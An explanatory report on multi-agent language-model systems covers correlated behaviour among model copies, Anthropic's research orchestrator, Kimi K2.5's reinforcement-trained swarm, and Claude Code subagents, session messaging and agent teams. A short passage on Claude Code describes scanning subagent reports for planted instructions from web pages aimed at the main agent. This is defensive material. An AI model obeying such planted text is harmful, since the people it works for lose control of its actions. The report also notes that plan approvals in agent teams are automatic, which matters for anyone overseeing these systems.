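# How AI agents exchange plans and results: messaging standards, orchestrators and subagents

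## How copies of one model can act alike without communicating

Here, a multi-agent system is a program that runs several sessions of a language model at once and has them work on parts of one job. The sessions often run the same model, so they tend to work in the same way whether or not they communicate. Their work may be similar or fit together well because they exchanged plans and results, or only because they run the same model, and the work alone doesn't show which.

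### Weights, instances and the context window

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour. The developer sets them during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

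An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Copies of one model share the same weights but differ in their context windows, the text each copy can take into account at a given moment. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the context window to a "working memory". Instructions, messages, documents and the model's own output all take up room in it. Most current Claude models can hold a million tokens, though accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

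The comparison with memory makes the arrangement sound somewhat better than it is. An instance's only record of the conversation is the text that the developer's program supplies. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, by default the program has to send the full conversation with every request, and the developer can write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's.

A model that only produces text needs other software to carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, the tool call. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run a test. The developer's program, or Anthropic's server, runs the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. An agent is a model instance that uses tools in this loop to pursue a task.

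Suppose one copy discovers after an hour's work that a test fails only on Windows. The discovery is in that copy's context window and in any files it wrote. The model's weights have not changed, so a second copy does not have this information. It can get it only as text, either in a message or through shared state, meaning a file, task list or data record that several agents can read and change. A new session likewise depends on text from earlier ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes from earlier sessions in a file named MEMORY.md and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes into each new session, whichever limit comes first.

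### Three ways in which copies' actions come to be related

Copies of one model can act alike without exchanging anything because they share weights and see similar input. This report calls that correlated behaviour. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests such as "Name a tree", running each request eight times per model, always in a fresh conversation. Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" for a fruit and "gouda" for a cheese in all eight runs, though no run had access to any other. The amount of agreement varies considerably between models. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its descendant v3.2 did so in only 7. Shared weights alone therefore do not determine how much copies agree, and a builder has to measure it for the model in question.

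Some of the similarity comes from the question and would appear between any two respondents. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that single models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models also resemble one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to how that paper measured similarity. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still exceeded the similarity threshold that the earlier paper treated as convergence. The earlier paper's own same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

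The input's effect on how alike copies act is clearest when one line of the prompt changes and the rest stays the same. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran such a test in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, using groups of four separate calls to one model. Each call decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that took part. With a private random identifier in each prompt, groups of GPT-6 Sol and of Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as four independent draws would. When all four prompts had the same identifier, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected if the calls had chosen independently.

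This barely changed the average rate of participation, but it showed in the loss. Four independent draws at a rate of 1/3 have an expected loss of (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056, while four identical draws have an expected loss of 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. Ezaki and colleagues measured 0.21 and 0.19 for the two models. Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. That rule is reasonable for one agent, but it makes four agents with the same identifier all choose the same way. With an explicit instruction to choose at random and independently, 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous. Putting a private random number in each prompt removed the problem. A ticket number or record identifier that every copy receives is the same kind of shared line, so it could have the same effect in a working system.

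The second way is through an orchestrator, or lead agent, which divides a task, assigns the parts to agents it starts, called subagents, and combines the results. Two subagents can do work that fits together without communicating directly, because the orchestrator reads one subagent's report and uses it to write the other's next instruction.

In the third, the workers affect one another without an intermediary, either by peer messaging (messages that agents send to each other directly) or through shared state. Shared state can have this effect even when nobody planned for it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that had not been told they had a partner read the partner's intermediate result from a store that their instructions described as being for their own convenience. This depended largely on whether agents wrote down an intermediate result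 at all and whether they checked the store again after the partner had written to it, and both habits vary between models.

A channel makes joint adaptation possible, meaning that a copy changes what it does because of what another copy reported or did, so that their actions fit together. A copy that receives a report and carries on exactly as before has not adapted. Nor have two copies whose actions fit only because a person gave them different jobs at the start. The definition fits orchestrators a little awkwardly, since the lead agent may do all the adapting while each subagent simply follows its instructions. A formal test can check whether a report caused a change only by comparing what the receiver does with and without the report.

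### Two copies and two bugs

Suppose a program starts two copies of a model on the same code, which has two known bugs, A and B, and asks each copy to fix one. Each copy picks bug A with probability 0.9, perhaps because A comes first in the list. If the copies can't communicate, both pick A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both pick B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they choose the same bug 82% of the time. If the second copy can read the first's choice before making its own, and takes the other bug 95% of the time, they choose the same bug 5% of the time.

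| Outcome | No channel | Second copy reads the first's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both fix A | 81% | 4.5% |
| Both fix B | 1% | 0.5% |
| One fixes A, the other B | 18% | 95% |

The second copy, taken by itself, used to pick A 90% of the time and now picks it 14% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95). The copies act less alike once they coordinate, because dividing the work means picking different bugs, so similarity is a poor measure of coordination here. If the job had been to agree on one bug and fix it together, 82% agreement with no channel would have been a fairly good result.

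The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that when N agents draw independently from one distribution, the probability that all of them pick the same target is the sum of p<sub>k</sub><sup>N</sup> over the targets, where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of target k. For two agents and two targets, the sum is smallest when each target has probability 0.5, and even then the agents pick the same one half the time. More targets can lower the risk in a single step, but the risk accumulates over repeated steps. With eight targets that two copies must clear two at a time, the chance that they never collide is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, about 27%.

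For one fixed prompt, the two draws in the example are independent and therefore uncorrelated. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly notes that agents that randomise independently with the same probability are uncorrelated, and that problems arise when they apply similar deterministic reasoning to a history they all see. The correlation in the two-bug case appears across prompts. If the model favours A with probability 0.9 in half of all code bases and B with probability 0.9 in the other half, each copy picks A half the time overall. Unrelated choosers with that overall rate would agree in 50% of cases, but the copies agree in 82%.

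Experiments with real models mostly agree with the example. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as to name a city. When the task was to match another instance of the same model, the models agreed 72% of the time, against 31% for people matching people. When the task was to differ, the models still agreed 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. The paper separates "primary" monoculture, the baseline likeness, from "strategic" monoculture, the adjustment that agents make when they are rewarded for matching or differing. This is close to the distinction between correlated behaviour and joint adaptation, but not the same, because a copy that picks an obscure city when its instructions reward difference is responding to those instructions and has learned nothing from the other copy.

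Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap in a task with several steps. Two copies of an open-weight Qwen model, which reasoned only about the scene in front of them, succeeded in 96.7% of episodes when both had to take each target together and in 40.7% when they had to split the targets up. Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" was no cure by itself. But when the prompt also told each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that fell to its label, success at splitting rose to 99.3%, with no messages at all. So copies can divide work without a channel, provided that their inputs differ somewhere and they have a common rule for using the difference. (The copies could see which targets remained after each step, and that is arguably a thin form of shared state.)

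There is also evidence that stronger models need less help. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of 13 models play single-round games without communication, telling each copy only that its counterpart ran the same model. The open-weight models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, struggled most in games that reward players for making different choices, and several scored close to the worst possible outcome. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the game-theoretic benchmark for players without a shared signal in nearly every type of two-player game. The study does not separate the effect of the models themselves from the effect of how their providers serve them. Still, copies in a current product may collide less often than small open models do.

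Agents that can communicate need to exchange very little to coordinate. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents that share one policy each broadcast a random string of bits. If the strings differ, the agents can use any fixed ordering of them to assign roles. In the two-bug case, the copy with the lower string would take bug A. The message changes what the receiver does even though it contains no information about the bugs.

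### Four questions to put to any deployment

1. Who can write to whom? Subagents may report only to an orchestrator, or they may also message each other. Agents that different companies run may exchange tasks over Agent2Agent, an open standard for that purpose. The answer should include every file and store that more than one agent can change, whatever its intended use.

2. What do they pass? It may be a bare result, a summary, a plan or the full record of the work. A note that says "one bug fixed" is of no use to a second copy that needs to know which one.

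3. Who can read it afterwards? If the first copy's note to the second leaves no record, a reviewer who later finds each copy on a different bug cannot tell adaptation from luck, which by itself would give that outcome 18% of the time.

4. Does it change what the receiver does? Delivery is easy to confirm and settles little. In the example the evidence of an effect is the fall from 90% to 14% in how often the second copy picks bug A, and only someone who had also run the two copies without the channel would know about the 90%.

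## How a lead agent divides work among subagents: Anthropic's research system and Kimi's agent swarm

Developers call the arrangement of a lead agent and its subagents the orchestrator-worker pattern. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, describes each new subagent by its role, model, set of tools and starting text. Subagents may therefore use the same model as one another, the same model as the lead, or different models.

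Public descriptions of two systems are detailed enough to trace a message through each. Anthropic's Research feature, from 2025, relies on written instructions to make its lead agent delegate well. The Kimi K2.5 agent swarm, released in 2026 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, instead uses a lead agent trained to delegate.

### A query in Anthropic's Research system

Research is a feature of Claude that answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's own connected documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design as of June that year. A lead agent received the user's question, worked out an approach, and saved its plan to an external memory. It saved the plan because the program cut the lead's context once it passed 200,000 tokens, and could have cut the plan with it.

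The lead then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and writes an instruction for each. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Early versions of the lead wrote much shorter instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. As in the two-bug problem, the subagents were copies, and only the lead's instructions could have given them different work. A fuller instruction (this one is invented) might read: "List the causes of the 2021 shortage of car chips, with a date and a source for each. Use company filings and the trade press. Leave out anything after 2022, which another agent covers."

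Each subagent searches in its own context window, often running three or more tools at a time. It reasons about each batch of results to find gaps and refine its next query, then returns its findings to the lead. The lead combines the findings. If it decides more research is needed, it can start further subagents or change its strategy. Once it has enough, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find the source for each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations.

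Early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic wrote rules into the lead's prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than 10 subagents with clearly separate responsibilities.

### What passes through the lead and what goes to files

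The lead agent passes instructions to subagents and receives their findings, and some detail is lost each time an agent rewrites something for the next reader. Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone. Its remedy is to have subagents save large outputs, such as code, reports or charts, in an external store and send the lead only a short reference. This keeps the output intact, and the lead doesn't use tokens copying it. But the reference contains little information about the output, so the lead has to open the file before the contents can affect what it does next.

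In the 2025 design, subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead could not redirect them while they worked. The lead waited for the whole set to finish, so one slow subagent could delay the entire job. If one subagent found a database in its first few minutes that answered every subagent's question, the others would keep searching, because the lead could pass the finding on only to the next round of subagents. Anthropic acknowledged this limit and expected that running subagents asynchronously, with the lead still active, would eventually be worth the added difficulty of keeping their results consistent.

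In the version Anthropic tested, the lead was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The two models have different weights, so shared weights don't explain any similarity between how the lead and a subagent acted. The models may well have habits in common, though, because Anthropic trained both.

### The 2025 figures

Anthropic found that this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. The wording suggests a relative gain, which would turn a score of 40 into about 76, but Anthropic published neither the two scores nor the number of questions. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the list among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed. This task is close to the best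 case for the design because it divides easily into separate parts.

A second analysis used BrowseComp, which tests whether browsing agents can find information that is hard to locate. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in performance, and token use alone explained 80%. Runs that used more tokens mostly did better, and Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

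In Anthropic's data, an agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic didn't report giving the single Opus 4 agent the same token budget as the multi-agent system in the 90.2% comparison. Unless the budgets were equal, the figure can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. Comparisons that hold the budget fixed are a better guide to whether dividing the work helps.

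Anthropic also reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its own early agents, which searched one step at a time. That figure combines the savings from running several subagents at once and from having each subagent use several tools at once.

### What Anthropic has advised since

Anthropic has become more cautious about this design since its June 2025 post, which is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reported that some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that a better prompt for a single agent did equally well. It also reported that multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, a range that includes the ratio from 2025. It said the main benefit of parallel subagents was thoroughness,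 not speed, because the extra computation often makes the whole job take longer than with one agent. This doesn't contradict the 90% time saving, which was measured against a different baseline.

The same article recommends using a subagent when a side task would fill the main agent's context with text it doesn't need. In its example, a customer-support agent has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a subagent can read it and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The article also warns against dividing work by type, with one agent writing a feature, another testing it and a third reviewing it, because each handoff loses context. It is usually better to keep work together when it depends on the same information.

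Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises teams to start with the simplest pattern that could work. In an October 2026 article on when to fold subagents into the main agent's loop, Anthropic argues that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

Restrictions on communication between subagents have also loosened. In *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, Schmid (2026) ranks four patterns by how much control the lead has over its subagents, and says better models have made it practical to keep persistent workers or let agents message each other directly. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate features for subagents, which report to their caller, and teams of sessions, which exchange messages.

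### How Moonshot trained the Kimi K2.5 orchestrator

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a lead agent with two special tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, the standing text that sets out its role. The other assigns that subagent a task. The lead can launch several subagents at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes. The lead creates roles to suit the job instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Moonshot's announcement, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, gives "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker" as examples of roles it might create.

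Moonshot trained the lead agent with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot generated several attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem.

Only the lead learned in this way. The subagents were frozen, meaning they ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treated their reports as part of the environment, like search results. Moonshot gave two reasons for freezing them. Training all the agents together tends to be unstable, and it is hard to know which ones to credit, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did good work. To save computation, Moonshot began training with small models as subagents and moved to larger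 ones later.

The reward had three terms:

r = λ<sub>1</sub> · r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> · r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

The last term, r<sub>perf</sub>, scores the final result. The first rewards the lead for starting subagents, because early in training it tended to settle into doing everything itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. The lead could earn this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Neither bonus measures whether the work was useful, and Moonshot reduced λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the final result earned a reward.

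Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could run, and counted the length in what it calls critical steps. In each stage of a job, the lead takes some steps of its own, normally one, and may start a group of subagents. The stage counts as the lead's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in the group:

CriticalSteps = Σ<sub>t</sub> ( S<sub>main</sub><sup>(t)</sup> + max<sub>i</sub> S<sub>sub,i</sub><sup>(t)</sup> )

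Suppose the lead takes one step and starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. Splitting the 30-step part evenly between two subagents reduces the critical steps to 16 and leaves the total unchanged. Adding a subagent that repeats the 10-step part leaves the count at 31. Dividing work evenly therefore lowers the count. But the count measures time, so ten subagents working for 15 steps each count the same as one.

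The training tasks required wide searches, deep searches with several lines of reasoning, long-document analysis, and large downloads. The prompts included no instruction for the lead to work in parallel, but the tasks were hard to finish within the limits any other way. Accuracy and the degree of parallelism both rose during training.

### Speed and score in Kimi K2.5 and its successors

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. One of them, WideSearch, tests how well an agent collects facts across a broad search. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of required items the agent found with the share of its items that were correct. Another benchmark is Moonshot's own, with tasks designed to reward parallel work.

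| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp seems to come from staying within the context limit. In *Kimi K2.5*, the single agent that scored 60.6 had a context window of 256,000 tokens, and any question that overran it counted as a failure. The same model scored 74.9 alone when the program discarded the agent's history each time it grew too long. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher than that, on a benchmark that Moonshot ran only once. Moonshot also describes the swarm as a way of managing context, in which each subagent keeps its own working text and sends back only what is relevant.

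The results on speed are more favourable. Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given score on WideSearch, and the swarm was 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, depending on the target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. WideSearch tests the collection of many separate items, where subagents rarely have to wait for one another, so the time saving may not carry over to jobs whose steps depend on each other.

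These comparisons also don't show how much the training contributed, because none of them includes an untrained lead agent with the same tools and a well-written prompt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It adds that outsiders can't reproduce the details.

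In the next version, Kimi K2.6, the lead can direct up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps while taking 15 steps itself, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The limits for K2.5 were 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. The news site Claw Times reports a score of 86.3 on BrowseComp for the K2.6 swarm.

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger model with a million-token window. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4 with that window and no context management, 12 points above the K2.5 swarm. The announcement mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events that used more than 20 subagents at once, but doesn't explain how the model learned to direct them. K3 is also stronger in other ways, so the scores don't prove that the swarm had become unnecessary. They do fit Anthropic's recent advice that one of the main reasons to divide a search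 weakens as windows grow.

### Delegation by prompt and by training

| | Anthropic's Research (2025) | Kimi K2.5 agent swarm (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the lead comes to delegate | Detailed rules in its prompt | Reinforcement learning and a short prompt |
| Models | Opus 4 lead, Sonnet 4 workers | K2.5 lead, workers based on K2.5 |
| What a worker returns | Findings, or a reference to stored output | One message, sometimes with files |
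| Redirecting a worker midway | Not possible | No tool for it |
| Messages between workers | None | None |

Anyone judging a prompted lead can start by reading its prompt. Anthropic's published prompts include the instruction, quoted by the software developer Willison, that the lead "MUST use parallel tool calls". If the lead starts too many subagents, the builder can change a line and try again. But Anthropic found that small changes to the lead could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

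The Kimi prompt is much less informative. It introduces the two tools and asks the model to finish tasks efficiently, but it has no rules on how many subagents to use for a question. The lead agent's habits of delegation are in its weights, and the practical way to learn about them is to watch it work on many different jobs. A trained lead may also work better with the subagents it trained with than with others. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, but a builder who wants to replace the subagents with another model should check that the lead still delegates sensibly.

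The difference is one of degree, because a trained lead still follows written instructions. In the longest example in *Kimi K2.5*, a user supplies 32 video files containing 24 hours of play from one computer game and asks for a web page with a timeline. The lead starts 32 subagents, one per file. Its recorded reasoning mentions a rule in an instruction file to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the decision to divide the work came at least partly from a written rule.

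Software can also make some of these decisions instead of the lead. In Anthropic's design, the lead alone decided when the research was complete. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), another research system, the surrounding software audits the lead's report before accepting it. If the audit finds two or more unverified claims, or even one contradicted claim, the software removes the lead's tool for submitting reports and gives the lead another turn, in which it can assign more work.

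### One query with a token budget

A user might ask, "Which of Europe's twelve busiest container ports have a funded plan to supply docked ships with electricity, and what will each plan cost?" The lead agent gives three ports to each of four subagents. According to the podcast site OCDevel, Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only one or two thousand. The budget below uses illustrative figures in that range.

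| Step | Tokens in the lead's window | Tokens in other windows |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | 2,000 | 0 |
| Four instructions of 500 tokens | 2,000 | counted in the next row |
| Four searches, each returning 1,500 tokens | 6,000 | 200,000 |
| One follow-up search | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Final report | 3,500 | 0 |
| Citation pass | 0 | 45,000 |
| Total | 15,000 | 265,000 |

The follow-up is needed because two of the first four subagents included the cost of connecting each port to the grid and the other two left it out. No subagent could notice this, because each saw only its own ports. The lead notices the mismatch when it compares the figures, and it sends a fifth subagent to find the connection costs for the remaining six ports. A better output format in the first instructions would have saved 20,000 tokens.

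The searches took up 220,000 tokens, of which the lead received 7,000, or about 3%. The arrangement is meant to reduce how much the lead has to read, but the reduction also loses information. If a subagent read that one port was about to cancel its plan and left that out of its report, the lead cannot detect the omission. A single agent would have had the page in its own context window. In 2025 the 220,000 tokens would have exceeded the lead's limit, but they fit easily into a current million-token window.

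The number of tokens a job uses depends on whether repeated processing is counted. The program resends the conversation with every request, so the model processes early text many times. If each subagent makes 20 requests and its window grows by 2,500 tokens each time, it processes 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 525,000 input tokens, and four subagents process 2.1 million. One agent making all 80 requests in a single window would process 8.1 million. Splitting the same reading among four windows therefore cuts the input tokens processed to about a quarter.

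The cloud provider Doubleword reported a much larger gap. A K2.6 swarm used 5.6 million tokens over 348 requests to work through a collection of documents, while a single Claude Opus agent was projected to use about 300 million, based on a run that covered about 7% of the documents. The comparison also used different models, and Doubleword sells access to the cheaper one. In the partial Opus run, 95% of the tokens were repeated text that had been cached, which costs much less than new text.

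Anthropic's finding that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens could still be right. The arithmetic above assumes that both systems read the same pages once, but real subagents duplicate some of each other's work, and a system with more context windows usually reads more. Anthropic also doesn't say in its 2025 post whether its multiples include text that the program sent repeatedly. Builders comparing two designs should count new and repeated tokens separately.

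### Whether the lead or the workers adapt

In both systems, the lead does nearly all the adapting during a job. Workers adapt to their own search results, but within a round, one worker's findings can't change what another does. In the ports example, the fifth subagent's work depends on that of the first four, but it never sees their reports and is linked to them only by the lead's instruction.

The Kimi video example follows the same route in a real run. The first 32 subagents each analyzed one video and saved the analysis to a file. The lead read the files, chose the most striking moments and started nine more subagents to cut short clips. One of the nine received a file name, a start time of 5 minutes 40 seconds and a nearly complete command to run. Its work fits the earlier analysis exactly, although it had almost no room to adapt.

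Agents can also adapt to each other over a longer timescale, through training. In Kimi's system, only the lead learned to work with the others, because the subagents were frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the reverse, in which search subagents train while the main agent stays fixed. In one scheme, the subagent earns a reward only when the main agent answers correctly using the documents the subagent retrieved, so the subagent learns to supply what that particular main agent can use. In both cases the adaptation happens before a job begins, so a record of one job could show agents working well together without any message that explains why.

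Workers can also influence later agents without messaging them, through text that those agents read. Anthropic built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description so that others would avoid its mistakes. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

Workers in the same round are isolated from each other partly by design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* claims that this structure avoids groupthink. It does stop a worker from adopting another's conclusion before looking for itself, but it can't remove the similarities that come from shared weights. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early research agents consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs, and Anthropic had to add guidance on source quality to the prompts.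 Four isolated workers with that habit could all return the same wrong figure, and the lead agent would be wrong to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

*ArcticSwarm* uses a more flexible arrangement in which agents share a message board. The lead can read and write to the board, and the software sets each subagent's access for each assignment. A builder could use this setting to keep subagents isolated while they search, then let them read one another's findings and adapt to one another when they review.

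## How coding agents message one another while they work

In both research systems, one worker's findings could reach another only through the lead. Coding tools now also let agents message each other directly. Anthropic's Claude Code offers several ways to do this, and OpenAI has built similar tools into its programming interfaces (APIs) and into Codex, its coding agent. Both companies changed these features repeatedly during 2026, so a limit that applied in June may no longer have applied by November.

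### Claude Code subagents, with and without names

An ordinary Claude Code subagent returns a final report to the agent that started it. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it starts with a task message that Claude writes, but without the main session's conversation or the files that session has read. Most subagents also receive the project's standing instructions, from files named CLAUDE.md, and a snapshot of the code repository's status. A fork is a subagent that instead inherits the whole conversation so far. Two forks share both weights and history, so they are probably more likely than other subagents to act alike without communicating.

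A subagent can start its own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

Claude can also give a subagent a name, which the SendMessage tool uses as an address for delivering text. A subagent with this tool starts with a list of the main conversation and every other named agent, but the list never updates. If Claude starts three named subagents one after another, the third's list includes the other two, but the first may not have the third's name until the third messages it.

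The November documentation describes naming subagents in sessions that start with agent teams, a separate feature, turned on. If such a session is interactive and the main conversation names a subagent when starting it, the subagent normally becomes a team member instead. Named subagents therefore remain subagents mainly in non-interactive runs, such as scripts.

Sending a message to a finished subagent resumes it with its full history. In an interactive session, if another subagent sent the message, the resumed agent reports to that subagent instead of the main conversation. The recipient of an agent's reports can therefore change during a job, and someone who reads only the main conversation could miss the change.

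In Claude Code, a subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as normal direction, so a lead agent can correct a worker midway through a task. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system could not do this. But no agent's message can approve a pending permission prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. Claude Code also scans each subagent's final report before the main agent reads it, because the subagent may have read a web page containing instructions aimed at the main agent. The scan marks text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages and adds a warning line to some reports, but it doesn't remove any text or judge whether the text is malicious.

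### Messages between separate sessions

A developer may have two Claude Code sessions open on the same project, each started by hand. In the week of 3 to 7 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a feature that lets such sessions message each other. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* says the feature was on by default by September. Claude can list the sessions it can reach and can send a message without the user asking, for example after a change that affects another session's work. The message is plain text and never includes the sender's history or files. In Anthropic's example, one session reports that a database migration has finished, names the new column, and says the other session can safely update its branch.

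The receiving copy reads a message between tool calls. If it is waiting on a 20-minute test, it won't read the message until the test finishes. If the session is idle, the message starts a new turn.

Claude Code may also hold the message for the user's approval. By default, it does this only when one session asks the user for permission before acting and the other skips those prompts. It drops a held message if the user doesn't answer within five minutes.

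Two copies of Claude Code could easily get into an endless exchange of acknowledgements. To prevent this, Claude Code limits how often one sender's messages get through, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 messages. A message can therefore fail to arrive, though Claude Code usually notifies the sender if both copies are on the same machine.

When a subagent messages another session, the message arrives under the name of the subagent's session, and any reply goes to the main conversation of the subagent's session. The subagent gets the reply only if the main agent passes it on.

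### Agent teams: a task list and a mailbox

In an agent team, one session leads and starts other full sessions as teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still described the feature as experimental and off by default in October 2026. The user turns it on with a setting, and it works only in interactive sessions. Once it is on, Claude can form a team while delegating ordinary work, even if the user didn't ask for one, because a subagent that Claude gives a name usually becomes a teammate.

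A new teammate receives a prompt from the lead and loads the same project instructions, skills and tool connections as a regular session. With one exception, it starts with the lead's permission mode, so if the lead skips all permission checks, its teammates do too. It runs on the lead's model unless the user or a setting specifies another. It doesn't inherit the lead's conversation, so the lead has to include any relevant details in the prompt.

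Each task on the shared task list is pending, in progress or completed, and may depend on other tasks. If "write the fix" depends on "find the cause", no teammate can claim "write the fix" until someone completes "find the cause". Claude Code then unblocks it automatically. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that finishes one can claim the next unassigned, unblocked task.

If two copies look at the list at the same moment, both could see that task 3 is pending, claim it, and do it. Claude Code prevents this with a file lock, which lets only one agent at a time make a claim. The second agent finds task 3 already in progress and has to take another task. In the two-bug problem, this would reduce the chance of both copies fixing the same listed bug from 82% to zero, even if both still preferred bug A.

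The list is accurate only if teammates keep it up to date. Anthropic warns that they sometimes fail to mark finished work as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. Some agents lack the tools to use the list and have to coordinate by message.

Each agent has a mailbox, which is a JSON text file. The SendMessage tool adds an entry to the recipient's file, and Claude Code delivers it without the recipient having to check. The sender gets an error if the write fails. When a teammate stops work, Claude Code sends the lead a notice with the teammate's final answer.

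Any teammate can write to any other by name, but each message has one recipient. If each of n teammates sends an update to all the others, that takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 20 for five teammates and 90 for ten. Each message also takes up room in the recipient's context window. This is one reason to keep teams small. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, with five or six tasks each.

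Anthropic's documentation also describes two features that a reviewer could easily misread:

- A teammate can prepare a plan and request the lead's approval before it edits anything. Claude Code approves the request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. An approved plan in the record is therefore no evidence that another agent checked it, although the usual permission prompts still apply to the edits.
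- Teammates have separate context windows but work on the same copy of the files. Anthropic recommended in October 2026 that each teammate own a different set of files, because two teammates editing one file can overwrite each other's work. Ordinary subagents can each have a separate working copy.

### The C compiler: 16 agents and no messages

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a much simpler arrangement in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a large program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates the account to 5 February 2026. Carlini also calls his arrangement "agent teams", but his agents had no mailboxes and no lead.

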